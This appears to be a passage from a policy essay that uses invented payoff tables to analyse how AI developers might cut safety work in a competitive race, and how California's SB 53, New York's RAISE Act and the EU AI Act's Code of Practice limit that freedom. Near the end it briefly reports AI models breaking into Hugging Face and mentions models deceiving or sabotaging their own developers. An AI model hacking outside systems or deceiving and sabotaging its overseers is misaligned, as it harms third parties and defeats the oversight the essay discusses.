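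| Probability of a race | Best decision now | Gain from deciding now | Gain from deciding later | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Keep safety work | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | Cut | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 75% | Cut | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 100% | Cut | 40 | 40 | 0 |

When a race is certain, waiting has no value because the developer has nothing left to learn. Yet this is also when it loses the most from the mandate, because it would definitely have cut safety work. The fifth premise is therefore right about the total loss, but mainly because a race makes such cuts profitable.

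A developer also loses more from a mandate when it is less certain how much cutting safety work would save, even if the average saving stays the same. Suppose cutting is equally likely to save 30 or 50. Always cutting would gain the developer nothing on average, because the average saving equals the cost of 40, but the option to cut is worth 5 because the developer would use it only when the saving is 50. If the saving is equally likely to be 0 or 80, the average is the same but the option is worth 20. A developer that can't tell how fierce competition will be therefore has more reason to resist a mandate than one that expects steady, moderate competition.

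The option's value also depends heavily on the gap between what cutting saves and what it costs. If the saving in a race rises by half, from 80 to 120, the option's value doubles. If the cost of cutting rises from 40 to 80, as it might for a while after an accident, the option becomes worthless.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes another pressure against cutting safety work. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices afterward. If he is right, a developer that drops good practices will find it harder to hire. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

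A close race can also leave less time to use the option to cut safety work. Pindyck notes that firms can't always wait, for instance when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. A developer that hears of a rival's launch halfway through its tests can only skip the remaining half. If that saves 40 instead of 80, it gains nothing by cutting, so it has to decide in advance whether to cut. The table shows that it would plan to cut if a race were likely. The mandate would then cost it 25 instead of 30 at a probability of 75%, and nothing at 25%.

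### When a rival can cut too

The example so far leaves out a rival's response. Suppose 60 of the 80 is advantage the developer takes from one rival and the other 20 is its own savings. The rival faces the same choice. The table shows the results in a race, with the developer's result first in each pair.

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its safeguards | 0, 0 | −60, 40 |
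| Developer cuts | 40, −60 | −20, −20 |

If both developers cut safety work, neither gains an advantage. Each saves 20 but loses 40 through liability and damage to its reputation, for a net loss of 20. Yet each is 40 better off cutting, whatever the other does. Cutting raises a developer's result from 0 to 40 if its rival keeps its safeguards, and from −60 to −20 if its rival cuts. Both therefore cut, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

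This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied that term to the leading developers. The formal race models are built on the same incentive.

A law that binds both companies moves each from −20 to 0, a gain of 20. A law that binds only one moves that company from −20 to −60, a loss of 40, and its rival from −20 to 40. The next table shows these effects multiplied by the probability of a race.

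| Probability of a race | Effect on each developer if the law binds both | Effect on a developer that the law binds alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +5 | −10 |
| 75% | +15 | −30 |

The fifth premise assumes that the developer gets nothing in return for losing its freedom to cut safety work. In that case, a more likely race makes the mandate less attractive to the developer, but it can have the opposite effect if the developer's rivals lose the same freedom.

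A promise between the two companies would not be enough, because each could gain 40 by breaking it. A penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter this, or 80 if inspectors catch only half of violations. The threat of retaliation could also deter companies that compete repeatedly.

Real laws bind some rivals and not others. Suppose each developer would lose a total of 60 to its rivals if everyone cut, and a share *u* of that would go to rivals the law doesn't cover. With the law, a covered developer ends up with −60*u* instead of −20, so its gain is

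20 − 60*u*

The developer gains if *u* is less than one third and loses if it is more. This assumes that developers are alike and that each uncovered rival takes the same amount of business with or without the law. Even so, the formula shows that it matters where a developer's customers would go and whether the law applies there too.

### Rivals beyond the reach of American law

The leading American developers are one another's closest rivals, and a single American law can bind them all. When OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring that used extra compute in August 2026, it held back alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI chose to hold back, so it must have thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. But doing so gave its main competitor time to catch up or move further ahead.

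Chinese developers are the most important rivals that American law can't easily reach. Many publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so companies in an American state could use the models without dealing with the developer. The state would struggle to fine a developer that does no business there. Small American developers also fall outside the main duties in California's law, but few of them compete at the frontier.

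In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and was "quickly catching up" with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The same week, Anthropic said that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to emphasise the threat. In its paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies still had a substantial lead in computing power.

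A close rival takes little business from a developer if the two serve different customers. In January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had almost never lost a corporate contract to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The remark predates Kimi K3, and a count of lost contracts misses start-ups that download an open model without ever asking Anthropic for a quote.

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), drew a similar distinction in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that most open models compete "on cost, control, and latency" and not at the frontier. (Latency is the time a model takes to respond.) By November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described cheaper Chinese open-weight models as eroding the American companies' commercial edge. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company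 can lose routine work to a cheap model while keeping the customers who need the most capable one.

Which rivals benefit from a mandate therefore depends on whether it causes delay or expense. Suppose a law holds back an American developer's new model for five weeks, and the best Chinese models are several months behind. A customer who wants the most capable model will probably turn to another American developer, which has to follow the same law. If the law instead makes every use of a model more expensive, price-sensitive customers may switch to a Chinese one. In the formula, *u* is likely to be low for delay and higher for running costs. But if Chinese models caught up, delay would send customers to them too.

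Distillation makes the effect of delay harder to predict. If Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models, as Anthropic says, a model released five weeks later also reaches them five weeks later, so American developers would keep part of their lead.

These facts suggest that a mandate covering all the leading American developers could benefit them in their race with one another. The facts don't show that the uncovered share is below one third, because the companies don't say in their statements how many customers would switch, or to whom.

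### Developers' calls for common rules

If the two-company example describes the industry, developers should prefer a common rule to holding back alone. Many of their leaders said in 2026 that they did. In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated way to pause AI development. It warned that a slowdown without coordination could let the "least cautious" companies catch up, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Developers would need to verify that their rivals had stopped, so that nobody could secretly use the pause to get ahead.

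The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone.

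The September proposal by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguishes between what one company can do alone and what requires the others:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers.
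- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety research without sacrificing "commercial advantage" or the American lead. In the two-company example, this is the move from −20 to 0. His argument also fits the behaviour of his company, Anthropic, which acted alone on the step that required relatively little sacrifice but made the step that required more depend on its rivals.

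OpenAI went further in its September statement, asking Congress for mandatory national requirements. Lehane wrote that AI which speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI said it would work with other developers on voluntary standards in the meantime. At a staff meeting that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rivals (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

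Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development in November. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

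These statements support the claim that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone. They are weaker evidence that the companies would accept a binding rule, because a company gives up nothing by asking for an unspecified limit. The four California bills that Lehane endorsed in the same statement are more specific, but they would hardly restrict OpenAI's work on frontier models. Two would set up systems for approving outside assessors and regulating AI auditors, one would protect children who use companion chatbots, and one would apply to companies that make synthetic genes. A developer's support for a bill with a fixed testing period, or a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cutting safety work, would be better evidence.

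The executives have also found it easier to agree that development should slow than to act on that view. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) called their shared view "rare agreement". Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree.

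Antitrust law is another obstacle. Two companies that agree to develop their products more slowly are agreeing to compete less, which American law often forbids. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute avoids much of this problem because legislators set the rule and the companies don't have to agree among themselves.

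### Do common rules protect incumbents?

Critics suspect that leading developers want rules because rules would protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also supports regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

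Changing the example slightly shows why a leader might gain more than its rivals. Suppose that when both companies cut, the challenger takes a net 30 of business from the leader. The leader ends up at −50 and the challenger at 10. A law binding both returns them to 0, so the leader gains 50 and the challenger loses 10. If leaders mainly wanted to protect their position, challengers should object. Yet Karpf, who describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. This counts against the idea that the proposal is only a way for Anthropic to hold off its American rivals, though all three companies could still benefit from rules that keep newcomers out.

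A fixed compliance cost is the most direct way for a law to favor large developers over small ones. If a law costs every developer 10 a year, a company with revenue of 1,000 pays 1% of it and a company with revenue of 50 pays 20%. Exempting smaller developers removes this burden, so Lehane wants frontier requirements to apply only to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, without "entrenching incumbents". But each exemption also increases the share of business that can move to rivals the law doesn't cover. A threshold based on what a model can do handles this better than one based on revenue, because it exempts small companies only until they build something dangerous.

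In August 2026 the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that whether regulation constrains companies or protects them depends on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself (Fortune, 2026). He is right about the first point, so the critics' charge that regulation protects established companies has to be tested against each provision. A duty to test dangerous models gives an established company little protection from a newcomer with a safe model. A licence that only large companies can afford, or a restriction on publishing model weights, would protect it much more.

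Amodei's proposals on China are more open to the charge of commercial self-interest. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). With such controls, American developers would lose less business to rivals that American rules don't bind. This would make a common American rule easier to accept, but the controls would also weaken some of Anthropic's competitors. A Chinese technology commentator quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) saw only the commercial motive, but the newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own interest in the dispute.

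A rule that serves a company's interests can also be good for everyone else. In the two-company example, a common mandate benefits both companies and prevents whatever harm their cuts would have caused. But customers could lose if companies used a safety agreement to delay products or avoid competing on price. That risk is a good reason to prefer a law to an industry agreement, and to have people other than the largest developers write the law. Amodei has had limited success persuading legislators so far. By December his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

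### Delay and the American lead

A mandate that is expensive for an American developer may cost the United States very little. If the developer loses 60 of business, the country as a whole loses nothing when that business goes to another American company, but it loses all 60 when the business goes to a Chinese one.

A law that applies only to releases threatens the American lead much less than one that halts development. In the earlier example, a developer tests each model for eight weeks instead of three. If researchers can work on the next model during the extra five weeks, every release comes out five weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer has to stop training until the tests are finished, the delays add up. At four models a year, it would be 20 weeks behind after one year, which could erase a lead of several months.

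People also disagree about how much the lead matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. He thinks Amodei has not shown how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, or why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a three-month lead is nearly as useful as a five-month lead, a country loses little by giving up two months. But if the first company to automate AI research gains a permanent lead, even a short delay could be decisive.

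Amodei wants to slow American developers while widening the American lead over China. Global Times quotes him as saying export controls could widen it significantly over three to five years. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow Chinese developers more than the safety rules slow American ones. But pursuing both makes it harder to bring China into a common agreement. China's commerce ministry reacted angrily to his essay, Stan reports, but some cooperation continues. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

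### Whether society loses anything

To compare the developer's loss with society's, suppose each company's safety cuts in a race also cause the public an expected harm of 50 (another invented figure), for which the company never pays.

| Law | Developer | Rival | Unpaid harm to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | −20 | −100 | −140 |
| Binds the developer only | −60 | 40 | −50 | −70 |
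| Binds both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The law that binds one company hurts that company but benefits the world by halving the harm to the public. If both companies are American, it also improves their combined result from −40 to −20. If the rival is foreign, American business loses 40, and the law benefits the United States only if enough of the prevented harm would have fallen on Americans.

This calculation assumes that the rival's model does no more damage after it gains customers, but the harm could grow if users move from a careful developer to a careless one. In the example, the law would make the world worse off only if the rival's harm rose from 50 to more than 120. That is unlikely if the two models are equally dangerous and the rival's user base grows by half, but possible if the law drives most users to a model without protections.

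Only part of the developer's loss should be counted as a cost to society. Cutting safety work is worth 80 to a developer in a race, but 60 of that is business taken from a rival. An analyst should separately count the benefit to customers of getting a better product sooner, which isn't the same as the developer's 60. The other 20 is a real cost to society, because it is staff time and computing power that the developer could have used for something else.

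The 20 should count as a loss even if the developer could save it only by endangering others. Some people would disagree. On their view, a developer that can no longer cut its biological safeguards has lost nothing it was entitled to, just as a factory that can no longer dump waste in a river gets no compensation because it never had a right to dump there. But almost every useful activity, including driving, puts other people at some risk, and a government that ignored what people would lose by giving these activities up would ban too much.

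An analyst can count the resources a mandate uses, the benefits it delays and the harm it prevents without adding a separate cost for the lost freedom to impose risk. That freedom has no value to society beyond what people would have done with it. The analyst must also measure costs and benefits against the same forecast of what would happen without the mandate. If that forecast includes a fierce race, it raises both the developer's loss from the mandate and the harm the mandate would prevent.

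A strict rule also preserves an option for the public, because legislators can relax it if it turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This favours starting with strong safeguards when a severe accident is plausible and evidence about the risk is likely to improve. The argument is weaker for routine tests that would prevent only small, repairable harms. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei, who wants AI development to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

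## What current laws fix in place and what they leave free

No law in force forbids cutting safety work outright, as the law in the two-company example did. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers write their own safety frameworks and change them later, so they only partly prevent such cuts. The EU's AI Act restricts developers more because it includes some requirements they can't rewrite.

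### Disclosure, self-chosen rules and fixed standards

Suppose again that a developer tests each model for eight weeks and wants to cut that to three. What it has to do depends on the kind of duty the law imposes.

| Duty | What the developer must do to test for three weeks |
|---|---|
| Disclose its safety work | Publish that it tested for three weeks |
| Follow its own framework | Change "eight weeks" to "three weeks" in the framework first |
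| Meet a fixed standard of eight weeks | Persuade legislators or regulators to change the standard |

In the earlier pricing example, cutting safety work in an intense race saves a developer 80 and costs it 40 in liability and reputation. If the probability of such a race is 75%, the option to cut is worth 30. If having to disclose the cut costs the developer another 10 in lost customers, the option is worth 0.75 × (80 − 50), or 22.5, a quarter less than without disclosure.

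A fixed standard removes all of the option's value if the developer obeys it. But if the developer could break the standard and risk only a fine of 5, the option would still be worth 26.25. A strict duty with a small fine can therefore reduce the option's value by less than publicity does.

### What the three laws require

The table compares SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Legislature and the European rules. The European column combines the AI Act with the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025).

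| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Covered developers | Revenue above $500 million and a model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
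| What they publish | Framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Same | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they sign the Code |
| How they may change it | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Same | Keep it state of the art, add a changelog and notify the regulator within five business days |
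| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An amendment made New York's law resemble California's. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. New York still gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California, it also requires them to register, renew their registration every two years and share the cost of the office that administers the law.

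The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission is reviewing it. Signing the Code is optional (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*), but the underlying duties still apply to developers that don't sign. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Providers that follow neither the Code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55, EU AI Act*).

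In both states, a developer must publish its report no later than the day it releases the model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Neither state sets a minimum amount of testing, so a developer that assessed very little can comply by accurately reporting that, provided it promised no more in its framework.

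In Europe, developers disclose less to the public but more to the regulator. Those that sign the Code send their full framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office is therefore better placed than any outside researcher to tell whether a developer has started doing less on safety.

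### Following a framework that the developer can change

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the framework promises eight weeks of testing and the developer stops after three, the Attorney General can sue. Before 2026, no American AI law required a developer to keep such a promise.

But the developer can change the promise at any time, because neither state requires advance notice or approval. A developer appears free to loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and publish the new rule up to 30 days later. It must justify the change, but neither law defines an adequate justification.

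Legislators in both states had considered stricter rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the earlier California bill SB 1047 would have required a way to shut a model down, safety measures before training and annual independent audits. The governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's original act prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act dropped this fixed but vague standard.

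Penalties shrank too. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. Under SB 53, it can't exceed $1 million. By the earlier estimate, holding back a €457 million model for 22 days costs about €2.8 million, so a developer could save more by releasing early than it would lose through one maximum fine. But it might commit several violations at once, and a lawsuit would also damage its reputation.

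European fines are large enough to change that calculation. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum for a provider with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million.

### How fixed the European standard is

Developers that sign the Code promise to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable". Each developer defines what is acceptable, justifies its definition to the AI Office and adds a safety margin. The Code therefore requires developers to stop if the risks are not acceptable, but lets them partly decide when that requirement applies.

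Other parts of the Code give developers less choice. A developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and must normally deliver the model report by release. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

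The quality of work the Code requires can still change with industry practice. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If all of them came to accept shorter tests, the legal requirement would fall too, a possibility the four-year cost example left out. "State of the art", which the Code requires for frameworks and model evaluations, is harder to lower because it refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology, to which academics and independent evaluators contribute as well as developers.

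The Code exempts developers from its security requirements for any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it also means that progress in open-weight models can release other companies from a legal duty.

### Dropping a risk category

Suppose a developer covered by all three laws wants to stop testing whether its models can manipulate large numbers of people, and deletes that risk from its framework.

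In California, a developer could probably drop a voluntary commitment on voter manipulation, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The developer would still have to publish its revised framework and a justification within 30 days. From January 2027, the same would apply in New York.

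Developers that sign the European Code must always assess four risks, including manipulation, so they cannot drop that category. They can change their tests, but they must still evaluate their models for manipulation and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

If the developer instead removed nuclear weapons from its framework, it might also violate state law in the United States, because both states include nuclear weapons in their definition of catastrophic risk. The developer could, however, replace a page of specific tests with a paragraph describing a more general approach.

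The European Code kept manipulation among the risks OpenAI covers, but with little detail. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A year later, it included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules. That framework sets out three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI's approach "remains exploratory". OpenAI writes that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

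This appears to fall short of the Code, which requires measurable tiers for manipulation and an estimate of the risk. But the public document only summarizes what OpenAI gives the AI Office, and the full version may contain more.

### A legal framework beside a voluntary one

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for complying with the law alongside their older voluntary policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic describes its voluntary policy as its view of best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

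Under this arrangement, the state can act if a company breaks or deletes a promise in its compliance framework. But if the promise is only in its voluntary policy, the company can argue that the promise was never part of the framework SB 53 requires it to follow. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its implied pause by changing its voluntary policy. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months and did not prevent this.

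The critics who accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework. Three months after that release, OpenAI published a separate compliance framework that has no rule linking cyber capability to safeguards against misalignment, so the same complaint would be harder to bring today.

They would still have two arguments. The first is that SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies fit that description. A court might decide that a company can't choose which of its safety policies counts. The second is that SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers voluntary policies, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

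OpenAI's compliance framework bars it from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". Other parts of the framework are less binding. OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts and "may from time to time" run lighter tests between full assessments, so it could stop doing either without changing the framework.

Keeping two documents, a compliance framework and a separate voluntary policy, also benefits the public. A company that can be fined for breaking any promise it publishes has a reason to publish only what it is sure to achieve, and a separate voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious goals. But an analyst who wants to know how much SB 53 limits a company's freedom to weaken its commitments should look only at the compliance framework.

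### Listing every changed promise

A general explanation of a revision can satisfy both the American laws and the Code. Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Readers could then check the list against the text.

Zhu thinks a redline showing every edit would satisfy this duty, and a developer can produce one with almost no effort. Zhu tested the idea on Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned. But the redline didn't show whether two of the five changes strengthened or weakened the policy, so the list Zhu describes would be more useful than a redline alone.

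Readers also need the old versions of a framework to verify what changed. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them. Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of the changes but can't check it against those texts. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the modified framework but doesn't expressly require it to keep the previous one online.

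New York could probably adopt Zhu's proposal without a new law, because the office that administers the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. California has no comparable rulemaking power, so its legislature would have to act. In Europe, the AI Office already receives every revised framework and could make the comparison itself.

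The proposal would make cuts more visible without forbidding any. In the pricing example, making it harder for a developer to weaken a promise unnoticed would raise the cost of a cut from 40 towards 50.

### Whether law freezes outdated practice

AI testing changes quickly, and a law that requires particular tests could force developers to keep running them after better ones exist. If a law fixed testing at eight weeks and new methods did the same job in two, developers would waste six weeks on every model. Anthropic made this argument when it asked Congress for rules that don't "lock in specific technical approaches".

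The objection has little force against the state laws, because they don't prescribe tests. Developers must review their frameworks every year and can replace an outdated method whenever they like. The Code names some methods, mostly as examples, and recognises more efficient alternatives that are at least as safe. The experts who led the drafting have asked for a way to update it regularly, with emergency updates in rare cases, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

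Definitions are more likely to go out of date. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can enact them.

California's definition of a critical safety incident has already proved too narrow. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the state's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model's hack of another company can fall outside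 every part of the definition if it hurts no one.

The objection is therefore strongest against laws that would leave developers little room to cut safety measures. A law requiring an eight-week test would stop a developer from cutting the test to three weeks, but also from switching to a better two-week test. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring a result, such as a minimum success rate at blocking attacks, instead of a method. But they would need a reliable way to measure that result, which doesn't exist for most catastrophic risks.

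### Whether enforceable promises shrink

Another objection is that developers will promise less once a broken promise can lead to a fine. A company that promises eight weeks of testing and delivers seven breaks the law, even though it tested for longer than a competitor that promised three weeks and delivered three.

The expected fines for breaking a promise are trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. If the company sees a 10% chance that it will break a promise, and expects the full $1 million fine if it does, making the promise costs it $100,000 in expected fines. Investigations, lawsuits and bad publicity would cost more.

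If fear of liability were a strong influence, there should be signs of it in frameworks revised since January 2026. Anthropic's large revision in February 2026 isn't such a sign, because the company had already moved its legal commitments into another document and was weakening a policy it considered voluntary. Google DeepMind and Meta face the same California law, but in Zhu's data both strengthened more existing promises than they weakened in 2026 and added new ones.

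xAI is a better test, because it wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with SB 53. When it revised that framework in June 2026, it weakened, removed or relocated 24 promises and strengthened 10. That is what the objection predicts. But in August 2025, before California had passed the law, xAI weakened 17 and strengthened 10. The share of weakening changes rose from 63% to 71%, too small a difference to attribute to the law on the evidence of one company.

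The wording of the compliance documents is more suggestive. Anthropic's promises on security audits became vaguer when it moved them into its compliance framework, and OpenAI's compliance framework relies heavily on the word "may". Lawyers appear to have written these documents with enforcement in mind. This doesn't show that the companies do less safety work, or that they would have promised more in public without the law. Comparing each company's successive compliance frameworks would give stronger evidence, but that is impossible for Anthropic because it withdrew past versions.

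Legislators could answer this objection by setting a minimum that every developer's own rules must meet. The Code partly does this by requiring developers to address four risks. A minimum brings back the problem of freezing rules in place, so it works best for requirements that are unlikely to become outdated, such as which dangers to test for, when to publish the results and whether outsiders take part.

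### Proposals that would remove more of the option

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI "once fought", although IAPP wrote in 2025 that the company had not publicly opposed it.

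OpenAI had announced its own monitoring of models in training three days earlier, so the amendment would mainly cost it the freedom to stop.

How much freedom such a law would remove depends on details the request leaves open. OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not a model that sabotaged its own developer's research. Unless the law specified how much activity developers must monitor, they could comply by checking a small sample.

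OpenAI presented the change as a step towards national rules. In *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) reports that the company supports "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that could later become a national standard.

OpenAI made the proposal in a public statement, not a bill, only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has also called it a mistake that the law didn't cover the hack. The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September dealt with other subjects.

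A federal law could limit developers' freedom to cut back on safety more than any state law, or restore some of that freedom. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would rarely stop a developer from shortening its tests, because a shorter test seldom creates such a risk by itself.

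Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. If it overrode California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks without replacing it, developers would again be free to depart from those frameworks. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", so the leaked draft doesn't establish which state duties the company wants to keep.
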